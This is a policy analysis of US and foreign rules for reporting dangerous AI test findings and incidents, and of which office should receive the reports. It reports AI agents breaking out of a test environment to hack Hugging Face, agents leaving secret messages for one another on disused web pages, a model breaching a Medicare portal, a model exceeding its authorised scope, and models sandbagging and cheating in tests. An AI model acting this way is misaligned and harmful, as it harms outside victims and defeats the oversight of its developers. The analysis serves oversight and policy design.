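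No threshold or confidence level can solve this. Lowering the threshold from 50% to 30% would catch this model, but it would also flag many weaker models because their developers had tested them properly. A developer that tested even less thoroughly would still avoid reporting.

Safeguards change the result even more. With them on, Dunlin 4 succeeded in none of its 20 attempts, so a developer that ran only that test would have nothing to report under any of the three rules. If the model deliberately underperformed, the effect would be similar, and the developer might not know it was happening.

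The trigger must therefore define the ability as success under stated conditions. At a minimum, the developer should test with safeguards off and give the model the tools and computing budget that a capable attacker could afford. Such testing need not be expensive. GPT-6.2 Astra's successful Zero Energy runs had a median price of $168. At that price, 40 attempts would cost less than $7,000, and 400 would cost about $67,000.

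A fixed minimum budget will go out of date, though, and the most determined attackers can always exceed it. Since cyber scores were still rising at the largest budget that McFadyen and colleagues tried, a rule could require the developer to plot the success rate against the budget and estimate the rate at ten times the budget tested. The developer would have to report if that estimate reached the threshold. The estimate could easily be wrong, but the developer would find it harder to defend a low score if the curve was still rising steeply.

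Someone also has to check how hard the developer tried to elicit the model's full capabilities. A government tester who gets a much higher score from the same model has good evidence that the developer's elicitation was weak, whether the developer was careless or wanted to avoid a report. The benchmark that the government runs under Executive Order 14409 should catch some of these cases. But the NSA's testers can also fail to elicit a model's full capabilities, especially if they have only a few weeks with an unfamiliar model. As long as both the benchmark and the results are secret, a developer that knows its model can do better may never find out that the government has underestimated it.

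## Test results and incidents: where one duty ends and the other begins

Most reporting duties in American law apply to incidents, and a model that does alarmingly well on a test has not usually caused one. Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024) asked in *Message Incoming* whether a lab that found a new dangerous capability would tell the world, notify the government confidentially or quietly fix the problem before release. They proposed a voluntary national hub to receive such reports. The laws passed since mostly leave the choice to the lab until an incident occurs.

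### Findings, incidents and near misses

A finding is a conclusion, drawn from tests, about what a model can do or tends to do under stated conditions. An incident is an event in which a model, or someone who misuses or steals it, harms somebody or gets into a system without permission. A near miss is an event that could have done harm but didn't.

An incident happens on a particular date, often has a victim, and may still be going on. Officials first need to know who is affected and whether the danger is over. For a finding, which comes from many attempts and has no obvious date, they first need to know how the developer ran the test.

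In 2026 some events were both test results and incidents. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta accessed or tried to access outside systems during testing, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*. The logs of such a test are a record of a break-in at a company and also evidence that the model can carry one out. A developer that treats them only as research may be slow to warn the victim, while one that treats them only as an incident may fix its test environment and never report what the model can do.

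The most workable way to separate findings from incidents is by what the model affected, regardless of why it was running. It is an incident if the model got into a system that the tester neither owned nor had permission to attack. GPT-6 Astra's supply-chain attacks in UK AISI's exercise took place inside a simulation, so they are findings, but the same attacks on a real software project would have been incidents. If a model gets past its developer's real monitoring without affecting anyone outside, that is a near miss, which belongs with incidents because a real protection has failed and the developer has something to contain.

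### California's law

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It requires developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their modification or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
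- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of American and international rules, notes that all current US state bills use similarly high thresholds, while the EU also counts harms such as disruption of infrastructure.

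Only the deception clause can apply when nobody has been harmed. If thieves copied the weights of a model that can take over company networks, the developer would not owe California an incident report until somebody was hurt, though a warning would be most useful before then. The deception clause excludes deception in an evaluation designed to elicit it.

The legislature wrote in the act's opening findings that incident reporting helps the government respond if "advanced capabilities emerge" that may threaten the public, but the emergence of a capability is not one of the four events.

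A developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report can be very short, since the form only has to cover the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a plain description and whether the event involved internal use. The statute's reporting section, reproduced by Counsel Stack, lets the office pass reports to the federal government and requires it to produce an anonymised summary each year from 2027.

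Two other duties in SB 53 do concern test results, and both apply only to large developers. Before or when they deploy a new frontier model, these developers must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results. They must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

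The duty to send these summaries matters because it covers models the public has never seen. But the act sets no minimum content, so a developer could probably comply by writing that it had assessed the risk and considered it low, without giving any scores. An official would have trouble using such a summary to decide whom to warn. Even a detailed summary might arrive three months after the result.

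### New York's law

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version, which brought several definitions into line with California's, on 27 March (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) lists the same four kinds of critical safety incident.

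New York's deadline is much shorter than California's. Under the New York State Senate's *§ 1422. Reporting* (2026), a developer has 72 hours to report an incident after determining that it has occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe that it has. California's clock starts when the developer discovers the incident, so a developer could argue that a strong suspicion is not yet a discovery. New York's reports go to a new office in its Department of Financial Services. Large developers must also send the office summaries of internal risk assessments every quarter, unless it agrees to a different schedule. A large developer that fails to report an incident faces a penalty of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for later violations, according to IRMI's *NY RAISE Act Critical Safety Incident Reporting*.

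An earlier version of the bill, published by the New York State Senate, covered much more. It required developers to report "safety incidents", which included a model acting autonomously without a user's request and the critical failure of technical controls, if the event gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". TechRepublic's *RAISE Act* also describes a duty to report events that showed greater risk as well as known harm. New York kept that version's 72-hour deadline but dropped many of the events it would have applied to.

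This was probably a bad trade-off, since a short deadline doesn't help if the event doesn't count as a reportable incident. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill with its own 72-hour deadline, would remove the requirement that stolen weights or loss of control cause death or injury before they count.

### A bill that covers capabilities as well

In June 2026 Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill that would put findings and incidents under the same duty. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), the Commerce Department would choose which models and developers to cover. A developer would have seven days to report once it knew or reasonably believed that any of these had occurred:

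- the model tries to evade oversight, deceive evaluators, get around safeguards, resist being shut down or gain unauthorised access
- someone steals the weights or makes a credible attempt to, or the model tries to copy them out
- the model has capabilities that could materially help cyberattacks on important software or infrastructure
- the model shows, unprompted, that it can materially speed up or automate AI research, with possible serious implications for security
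- the model has capabilities that could materially help people obtain chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons
- a serious incident nearly happens, and only luck or an outsider prevents it

Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, who supports the bill, argues in Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence* that the government needs a "reliable window" into dangerous capabilities and that the bill would provide one without dictating how companies innovate. The bill's list comes closer to what officials need than the state laws' lists, because a model that could help a novice make a virus would be reportable before anybody tried to use it that way.

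The bill's drafting suits incidents better than capabilities, though. The reporting period starts when a developer reasonably believes that something "has occurred", but a capability does not occur on a particular day. A capability trigger also needs a measurable threshold, and the bill sets no score or test conditions, relying instead on phrases such as "materially enable". Read literally, the cyber item would cover most leading models of 2026, since Claude Mythos Preview could already take over a small simulated network in April. Commerce would have 180 days to issue guidelines, and their quality would determine how well the bill worked.

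The exception for tests is also difficult to apply. Misbehaviour does not count if it arose solely in an evaluation designed to elicit it, the model was not in production use, and the behaviour does not indicate what the model would do in deployment. A developer can nearly always argue that a test was artificial. It would be better for the developer to report the behaviour and explain why it might be misleading. The exception applies only to misbehaviour, so a developer could not use it to withhold a cyber or weapons capability found in a test.

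Moran tries to give developers less to lose by reporting honestly. The government could not use a report to regulate the developer or take enforcement action against it, except to enforce the reporting duty itself, but it could still act to prevent the danger. Failure to report could cost the developer up to $2 million for each day of a continuing violation.

The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 25 June (LegiScan, *Bill Texts*, 2026). If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January, a member will have to reintroduce it in a House with a Democratic majority. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts that majority at 259 seats or more.

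### What the developers have proposed

On 9 September OpenAI called for national rules that would include, in The Next Web's summary, "prompt written notice when a model circumvents security controls", in addition to clear rules on incident reporting. The Next Web's account gives no deadline or recipient for the notice.

The idea has an advantage over the state laws because the developer would not have to wait for an injury or estimate the chance of 50 deaths. It would only have to establish that a control was in place and that the model got around it. But Congress would have to define "security control". The notice would be a good way to report near misses if only real controls counted, but if a fake password prompt in a test environment also counted, developers would have to send notices about many exercises.

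The Next Web argues that large labs already do everything on OpenAI's list, so the rules would mainly burden smaller competitors. This argument is more persuasive for the proposed monitoring and pre-release tests than for the notice, which might take an afternoon to write. But the notice would not replace a duty to report findings, because a model that gives good advice on making a pathogen whenever a tester asks has not circumvented anything.

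A draft bill that Anthropic shared with members of Congress takes a different approach. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), developers would report major safety incidents to the Commerce Department, and outside evaluators would have 72 hours to report any "imminent enumerated risk". An evaluator might therefore have to report a danger before anyone was hurt, and it would have less reason than the developer to protect a release date. But the word "imminent" would exclude many findings that call for months of preparation, such as a model's growing skill in biology.

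### Three cases from 2026

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill* reports that in July 2026 OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible, according to OpenAI's August technical report.

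Another model gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June. The breach was discovered in August, and the government learned of it on 10 September.

The last case had no known victim. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported in late September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

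The table shows when reports would have been due if all three texts had been in force and had covered the developers. For Medicare, it assumes that the developer discovered the breach between 1 and 31 August.

| Case | SB 53 (in force), to California's Office of Emergency Services | RAISE Act (from January 2027), to New York's Department of Financial Services | Moran bill (proposed), to the US Commerce Department |
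|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 4 August, if the deception clause applies | 23 July, if the deception clause applies | 27 July |
| Medicare portal | 16 August to 15 September, if the deception clause applies | 4 August to 3 September, if the deception clause applies | 8 August to 7 September |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | No incident report; perhaps a quarterly summary | No incident report; perhaps a quarterly summary | Probably within seven days of the test results |

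Baker Botts notes that none of the incidents recently disclosed by leading labs caused widespread deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. Unless somebody was physically hurt, the Hugging Face attack counts under the two state laws only if the agents deceived OpenAI. Tom's Hardware reports that the agents communicated secretly by leaving one another messages on disused web pages, which is some evidence that they did. The exclusion for evaluations probably does not apply, because OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills, not whether they would deceive the company.

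OpenAI would still have to accept that the deception demonstrated a materially increased risk of catastrophe. METR's investigation in August found that the agents seemed mainly focused on how the test's scoring program worked, and a lawyer could use that to argue that no catastrophe was likely. But METR also counted about 700 agents that joined an attack on a real company, which suggests that a model with a trivial aim can still do serious damage. A cautious developer would report the attack, though one reluctant to do so would have a defensible case for not reporting it.

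The case for reporting is much stronger under the Moran bill, because the agents gained unauthorised access and showed a capability that could aid serious cyberattacks. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, which would have been enough to start the seven days. OpenAI's own proposal would also have required a notice, because the agents got out of their test environment.

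None of these texts would have required OpenAI to notify Hugging Face. The victim would have depended on OpenAI's goodwill or on an official passing the news along.

The government learned of the Medicare portal breach 84 days after it happened. Between 44 and 74 of those days passed before the breach was discovered, depending on when in August that was. Only better monitoring of the model's activity could have shortened that part of the delay. A reporting deadline could affect only the remaining 10 to 40 days.

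If the deception clause applied, a report on 10 September would have met California's deadline only if the developer had discovered the breach on or after 26 August. It would have been at least seven days late in New York and at least three under the Moran bill. But the state laws may well not have applied, because getting into someone else's system does not necessarily involve deceiving the developer. The Moran bill would cover unauthorised access directly. OpenAI's proposed notice would cover it if the model had circumvented a security control, which is likely in a breach.

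All three reports would have gone to American officials. California's list of bodies that can receive a forwarded report includes the state legislature, the governor and the federal government, but no foreign authority. The people running the portal might not have learned of the breach even if the developer had complied fully.

The **GPT-6.1 Astra** case best shows how a finding can fall outside the law. Neither state law treats poor test results as an incident. SB 53 requires a developer to publish its risk assessments when it deploys a model, but OpenAI shelved Astra. If OpenAI had used the model internally and assessed the catastrophic risk from that use, it should have sent a summary of the assessment to California's Office of Emergency Services by the next scheduled date. If the model never got beyond the testing team, that duty probably did not apply either.

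Under the Moran bill, OpenAI could have tried to rely on the exception for tests. It would have had to tell the government that the behaviour did not indicate what the model would do in deployment, which would have been awkward because it had cancelled the deployment over that behaviour. OpenAI's own proposal would have covered the tests only if the model had circumvented a security control, and exceeding its authorised scope in a simulation may not count as circumvention.

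The government had reason to know about the problem even if OpenAI noticed it and acted responsibly. A shelved model still exists and somebody could steal it, and its problems may recur in its successors. An official who read AISI's Zero Energy results for GPT-6.2 Astra could reasonably ask what had gone wrong with GPT-6.1 and whether OpenAI had fixed it.

### The difficulty of saying what counts

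The United States has already had trouble defining a reportable incident in ordinary computer security. In the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, Congress required organisations in sectors such as energy and health care to tell CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, about a substantial cyber incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it had occurred. But Congress left CISA to decide which incidents were substantial and which organisations had to report. The duty does not begin until CISA issues a final rule.

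CISA proposed a rule in April 2024 that would have covered more than 300,000 organisations. It defined a substantial incident by its effects, such as a serious loss of confidential data or a disruption of services. In its examples, a long outage of an important service counted, but a brief outage of a public website normally did not. Industry groups objected that the definition was too broad, and CISA missed its October 2025 deadline for the final rule. The word "substantial" had let Congress pass the law without settling the hardest question, which was what incidents count. An AI law that relies on "materially increased catastrophic risk" has the same weakness, and SB 53 leaves the developer to decide first whether the phrase applies.

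The 2022 act excludes events that threaten a system without compromising it. That is reasonable for companies that block attempted attacks every day. Near misses in AI deserve more attention because a protection that barely held against one model may fail against the next. There are also far fewer AI companies to hear from, at most 15 under the Commerce Department's abandoned proposal.

Each developer runs many tests, and models cheat in a lot of them. If developers had to report every attempt to deceive an evaluator within a week, officials could get so many reports that they missed the few that mattered. This is a good reason to require immediate notice only when a model affects something real, and to have developers count and describe cheating in their ordinary test reports.

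The 2022 act also puts the duty on the organisation that suffers the attack. If it had applied to the breach at Hugging Face, Hugging Face would have had to report what happened to its systems, but OpenAI would not have had to explain what its agents did. Officials investigating an AI incident need both accounts, especially when the victim does not know that the attacker was a model.

The simplest trigger in the act concerns ransom payments, which organisations must report within 24 hours. No one has to decide whether a payment was substantial, because an organisation knows whether it paid. An AI law could use events that are nearly as easy to recognise:

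- a model gains access to an outside system without permission
- a model disables or gets around a real security control
- a copy of the weights leaves the developer's control without permission

Developers could date each of these from their logs and send a short notice within 72 hours, before deciding how serious the event was. Some events would be trivial, such as an agent looking up a public web page during a test meant to run offline. Developers could list harmless cases like that once a month, as long as they promptly reported any event involving somebody else's accounts, data or private systems.

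Test findings need a separate capability trigger with its own deadline, because a useful test report takes longer to write than a notice of a break-in. When a test causes an incident, the developer should send both. Under this rule, OpenAI would have sent a notice in the Hugging Face case by 23 July, giving the victim, the dates and whether the attack had stopped. A week or so later, it would have explained in a test report what it had told the agents to do, which safeguards were on, how many runs ended in an attack and whether other models behaved the same way.

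## Which office should receive the reports

Reports on the same model could soon go to very different kinds of offices. California's incident reports go to an emergency agency, New York's will go to a financial regulator, and the Moran bill names the Commerce Department. Executive Order 14409 gives the leading role to security agencies such as the NSA. Some of these offices could judge a model's score on a hacking test but have few ways to warn a hospital, and others have the opposite problem.

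### What a recipient needs

Kolt and colleagues include both legal authority and resources under "governance capacity". It helps to separate them, because an office can have a strong law behind it and nobody to read the reports. That gives six qualities:

- technical skill, to notice that a low score came from a small token budget or that a high one came from cheating
- security, to keep the report from spies and criminals
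- access to those who can respond, such as software makers, health officials and the owners of power networks
- independence from politicians who favour or dislike a company, and from developers who want to release a model
- legal standing, meaning a law that establishes the office, protects what it receives and lets it ask questions
- enough staff to read a report on the day it arrives

No office needs all six qualities. The office that first receives a report most needs security, staff and good connections. Good connections let it borrow a virologist for an afternoon or ask another agency to issue a warning. Security has to be in place before reports arrive, because adding it later won't undo a leak, and staff have to read a report before outside experts can help with it. Independence is also hard to add later, because a superior who can suppress a report at the intake office can keep it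 from everyone else.

### One address or several

Kolt and colleagues suggest that different agencies could receive different kinds of information, with cyber findings going to a cybersecurity agency and biology findings to a biosecurity agency. Specialists would then see each report immediately, and a thief who broke into one agency would not get all the reports.

But some findings have no obvious specialist agency. GPT-6.1 Astra's tendency to exceed its authorised scope, for example, is neither a cyber finding nor a biological one, so a developer would have to guess where to send it. Separate agencies could also miss a pattern, such as three companies reporting the same new behaviour in one month.

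*An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* (Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee, 2024) proposes that a single office receive reports and pass them to specialists. It divides the work among "finders", who discover a dangerous ability, "coordinators", who sort and forward reports, and "defenders", who act on them. The coordinator would be a new office in the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Working groups would then handle each kind of threat. The Energy Department's nuclear security agency, for example, would lead on nuclear weapons. The most severe cases would go to the president and the National Security Council.

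The proposed office would have 15 staff and $8 million a year to handle between 100 and 1,000 reports. If each person works 220 days a year, the office could spend 33 working days on each of 100 reports, or a little over three on each of 1,000. Three days is enough to check a report's main claims and decide who needs it, but not to repeat a test. If every developer used a cautious trigger, false alarms could push the number of reports towards 1,000.

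A single address is better if the office forwards reports quickly. The main danger is that the office becomes a bottleneck, or that someone with power over it holds a report back. Automatic copies would reduce both risks. A developer could tick "cyber" or "biology" on the form, and the relevant specialists would get the main report when the intake office does. The sealed annex would go only to people who needed it.

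### The American candidates

The five main candidates have different gaps. The ratings below are rough judgements.

| Office | Skill | Security | Access to responders | Independence | Legal standing | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Strong | Can test in classified settings | Good inside government | In doubt | No law of its own | Few |
| NSA | Strong in cyber | Strong | Best among security agencies | Also wants models for its own operations | Strong | Many |
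| CISA | Mainly cyber | Experienced with cyber-threat data | Strong | No confirmed director since January 2025 | Strong | Many |
| BIS | Chips and export controls | Used to company secrets | Weak | Also enforces trade rules | Strong | Would need a new team |
| Fusion centre | Would borrow it | Strong, if built as proposed | Good | Companies would share in its governance | None yet | None yet |

#### CAISI

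CAISI has the most relevant experience. Its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave it access to major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. It also planned to work with its British counterpart to give both companies feedback on safety.

When CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, it said it had renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect the Trump administration's AI plan. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* describes the five companies as all the major US frontier labs, although Meta is not among them. NIST says CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations and become the industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing.

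CAISI's agreements already provide for part of a reporting channel. According to a March presentation by NIST (2026), they allowed confidential sharing of evaluation results to improve safeguards and testing methods. They also waived the developers' terms of service so that testers could try to jailbreak the models. CAISI had published research on how AI agents cheat in tests, and that experience would be useful if it had to interpret results like those for GPT-5.6 Sol.

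CAISI borrows much of its other expertise through a taskforce it chairs, Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS). The taskforce began in November 2024 with the Defense Department (including the NSA), the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security (including CISA) and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026, more than ten agencies were taking part, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. Members lend specialists and equipment and carry out joint tests and risk assessments.

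One of the taskforce's goals is to pass findings to national security agencies, so CAISI already has a way to reach many of the people who would need a report. This works less well for biology, because the National Institutes of Health mainly do and fund research, and the members NIST has named include no agency whose main job is preparing hospitals for an outbreak.

CAISI's leadership has been much less stable than its testing programme. In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, lost the director's job after four days. According to a Washington Post report cited by Tom's Hardware, White House officials were worried about his ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months and that NIST's director, Arvind Raman,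 became acting head.

CAISI also stopped publishing reports on models after administration officials, including Sean Cairncross, then the national cyber director, told it in June to halt them while agencies carried out Executive Order 14409. White House officials also told it to remove the announcement of its May agreements, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal story. The order's main deadline passed in August, but CAISI had still not resumed publishing in November. Despite the halt, the results of its joint test of Kimi K3 with UK AISI became public.

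CAISI gets $10 million a year, which would pay for 25 people and leave nothing for computing if each employee costs $400,000, as Kraprayoon and colleagues assume. The intake office they propose would take four-fifths of the budget. Without more money, CAISI could take in reports only by cutting its tests, which give it the skill to understand them.

#### The move towards the White House

In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House. They would report to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy. A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that CAISI's leaders needed to be closer to the people making AI decisions. The commerce secretary had reportedly invited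 Cairncross and Kratsios to help manage CAISI about six months earlier.

On 8 November, the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* described a looser arrangement, in which CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials who requested anonymity. Neither account describes a formal legal transfer.

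Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might change or play down findings to please the technology industry. CAISI's recent history gives grounds for this worry. A director had already lost his job, apparently over his links to one developer, and Cairncross was among the officials who had told CAISI to stop publishing. Staff might reasonably wonder whether they were expected to play down a serious problem in a model from a company the president liked, or exaggerate a minor one in a model from a company he didn't.

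Others think the move could bring CAISI more influence and perhaps more money. This is plausible too, because CAISI had been losing influence at the Commerce Department. Hindustan Times reports that the section on AI threats in the White House's June national security memorandum mentioned security officials but not CAISI. A warning may not lead to anything if the president's advisers ignore the office that sends it. Being close to the White House could get a dangerous result to the National Security Council in an hour instead of a week.

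CAISI had some distance from the president but was never independent, since the commerce secretary is a political appointee. Its public reports let outsiders notice if its findings changed. Losing both the distance and the reports is worse than losing either alone. If CAISI still published, outsiders could compare its results with those of UK AISI, which often tests the same companies' models.

CAISI could have influence without the White House controlling its findings. Career staff could sign and date their technical assessment, then send it to the White House, the relevant TRAINS agencies and a congressional committee at the same time. The president's advisers would have to put any disagreement in a separate document. Congress could also give the director a fixed term by statute, though Tom's Hardware reported in May that bills to give CAISI permanent legal standing had not passed.

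#### The NSA and CISA

The NSA is better than CAISI at protecting secrets, and it employs people to break into computer systems. It already has the leading role in designating covered models. The Federal Register text of Executive Order 14409 requires protections when developers give access to their models, including rules on insider risk, intellectual property and disclosure. A developer that shares a whole model would want similar protections for a report.

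The NSA is a poor choice as the only recipient, since it may want to exploit the flaws that others need to fix. Biology is outside its main field. It also does much of its work in secret, while the people who need a warning often work at a water company or on a software project and have no security clearance. The NSA would be much more useful as one of several recipients.

CISA, by contrast, can issue binding directives to civilian agencies and has long experience of sharing threat information with companies. Kraprayoon and colleagues add that its parent department also deals with chemical, biological and nuclear threats and with disaster response. CISA's ten regional offices could help it reach small hospitals and utilities. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, August 2026) describes a proposal to make CISA the lead agency for protecting AI models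 and data centres.

CISA has its own leadership problem. It has had no Senate-confirmed director since January 2025, and two acting heads led it before Trump nominated Michael LoSapio of the software company Palantir in November 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *Palantir CISO Michael LoSapio Nominated to Lead CISA*. The administration's first nominee had withdrawn in April after more than a year as the nominee. Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, also found that CISA was missing from the government's latest AI security project in October. If the White House leaves CISA out, the agency may learn late about dangers it should warn people about.

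Hiring is also slow, which would be a problem for any of the candidate offices. The US Tech Force, a federal scheme that had been recruiting cyber specialists, had hired only ten people in total by June, six months after its launch, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

CISA also helps run Gold Eagle, the AI cybersecurity clearinghouse that the White House launched on 14 July. Its job is to coordinate the discovery and repair of software flaws. National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) explains that it is separate from the framework for frontier models. Gold Eagle could help fix a flaw that a model finds in a web browser, but it has no obvious use for a report that a model helps novices grow viruses.

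Gold Eagle's funding is also uncertain. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Treasury did not specifically request money for the clearinghouse for the 2027 financial year. Experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) thought the government's promises were overblown but that the project could help organisations decide what to fix first.

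#### The Bureau of Industry and Security

Kraprayoon and colleagues chose BIS in 2024 mainly because it was already collecting reports under President Biden's order. It also knew about AI hardware from enforcing export controls and had contacts at companies that supply computing power. The main reason no longer applies because Trump rescinded the order.

BIS has the disadvantage of being an enforcement agency. A company that reports an alarming model may fear that BIS will use the information to restrict its exports. The memo acknowledges that developers might worry less about reporting to the AI Safety Institute, because its parent agency, NIST, is not a regulator.

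The Commerce Department may also fail to act on what its staff find. In CBS News's *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling*, one former official said that enforcement officers had seen suspicious activity at Asian sites that received Nvidia chips, but that the department's directors did nothing. CBS's sources were anonymous former officials who may have had grievances. But public records support part of their account, because the department had added no companies to its export blacklist since 9 October 2025. If political appointees can stop enforcement for a year, a test report could also go unread at BIS.

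#### A fusion centre

*Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) proposes a fusion centre for AI threats, which would bring together information that several organisations hold separately. Hersman is a researcher at GovAI and used to direct the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency. Developers would send the centre findings about their models and signs of misuse, and intelligence agencies would tell developers what real attackers were trying to do. The centre would start with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, because government and industry have fewer established channels for these than for cyberattacks.

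Hersman's main example of the need for a centre is a dispute in June 2026. On 12 June, the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, Mythos 5 and its safeguarded version, Fable 5. Anthropic disputed the reason, which it described as a narrow jailbreak, and restored access on 30 June after reaching an agreement. Hersman blames the dispute on a lack of shared facts and standard procedures. With a centre, both sides could at least have examined the same test before customers lost access, though they might still have disagreed.

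The best part of the proposal is that it would send information back to developers. A biology test is more realistic if its designers know which steps real weapons programmes struggle with, and that knowledge is mostly classified. CAISI can share some of it with the companies it works with, but Hersman argues that existing bodies lack the authority, secure computers and cleared staff to do so regularly.

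She models the centre partly on the National Counterterrorism Center, which combines intelligence from different agencies under rules that protect Americans' privacy. Her centre would not collect foreign intelligence or enforce the law, and companies would not hand over identifiable user logs. Regulators and prosecutors could not use a company's submissions to punish it.

The centre's independence from the companies is less convincing. Hersman suggests that developers share in its governance, pay some of its costs and lend it staff. Borrowing staff would help the government get people it cannot afford to hire, but an employee of one developer could read a rival's report or help decide how seriously to take their own employer's. Companies could reasonably advise on the form of a report and the security rules, but they should have no vote on what the centre concludes about a model.

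A new centre would also need premises, money and probably a law, and company staff would face a slow process to get security clearances. For the next year or two, the most practical arrangement in the United States is probably for developers to send reports to a single address at CAISI, with immediate copies of cyber findings going to CISA and of biological findings to health and biosecurity officials. The NSA could hold the most sensitive annexes. If Congress later creates a fusion centre, the centre could take over the classified part, and developers could keep using the same system for everything else.

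### Britain, the European Union and California

The Associated Press puts UK AISI's budget at roughly $80 million a year, about eight times CAISI's. The institute said in 2025 that it had more than 100 technical staff. It can therefore build expensive tests like Zero Energy and still have people free to examine a developer's results.

It has no legal power to demand a model or a report, and it cannot stop a release. It compensates by publishing its results and by working near people who can act, as the National Cyber Security Centre did after Zero Energy.

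The EU AI Office has the strongest powers. It is part of the European Commission, which under the AI Act can demand documents, test a model itself and require a company to restrict or withdraw it. The Commission can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission said in 2025 that the office had more than 125 staff, but many of them work on other matters, such as helping European companies adopt AI. Unlike an independent agency, the office has no budget of its own.

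These powers make it easier to get a complete report, but if the recipient can fine the company for what the report reveals, the company's lawyers may want to check every sentence. The office could partly solve this by letting developers send an early warning first and the full legal document later.

California's Office of Emergency Services (OES) is a general emergency agency, used to wildfires and earthquakes. SB 53 doesn't require it to employ anyone who can judge an AI test or give it the power to inspect a model. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation.

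OES can quickly contact hospitals, police and power companies, and its warning centre is open day and night. That may be more useful than technical expertise when the notice is about an AI agent inside a utility's network. But OES would be poor at assessing statistical results such as confidence intervals, so it should forward test findings to CAISI, as SB 53 allows.

More money would help CAISI more than stronger powers would, at least while the largest developers keep cooperating. The EU's powers matter most when a company refuses to cooperate, and CAISI currently has no way to compel such a company.

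### How the intake would work

Even a well-chosen office can miss a report if nobody has settled how to deliver it. OpenAI's first warning about Astra came on Friday, 7 August 2026. If the company had first told an office with ordinary working hours that evening, officials might not have seen the message until Monday, losing three of the 27 days before release. The attack on Hugging Face also began outside ordinary working hours, on a Saturday.

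Each developer therefore needs a named official to contact, with a deputy, and the office needs the same from each developer. The developer's contact should be someone who understands the test and can get an answer from the people who ran it, rather than a communications manager, who would mostly pass messages along. CAISI has had three heads since April, so the contact list should also give a shared phone number and address that stay the same when people leave. Both sides should check these details every three months.

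At least two people at each developer should have security clearances. Otherwise, the government may compare a reported finding with secret intelligence and be unable to tell the developer what it has learned. Hersman expects the cleared group to stay small and include only US citizens. She suggests giving other experts access to a single secret when they need it, and using "tear lines", which separate the secret part of a document from a version that more people can read. Engineers could then learn that they should block a certain kind of request without learning which foreign group had tried it.

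The clearance rules should not delay the first report. A finding from a company's own test usually starts out unclassified, and the engineer who made it may not be an American citizen. The office should accept the main report through an encrypted website that any authorised employee can use. Sealed annexes could go over a classified network or stay at the developer's premises for officials to inspect. Ordinary email, which BIS proposed for its quarterly notices, is adequate for reporting a planned training run, but not for describing how a model got past its safeguards.

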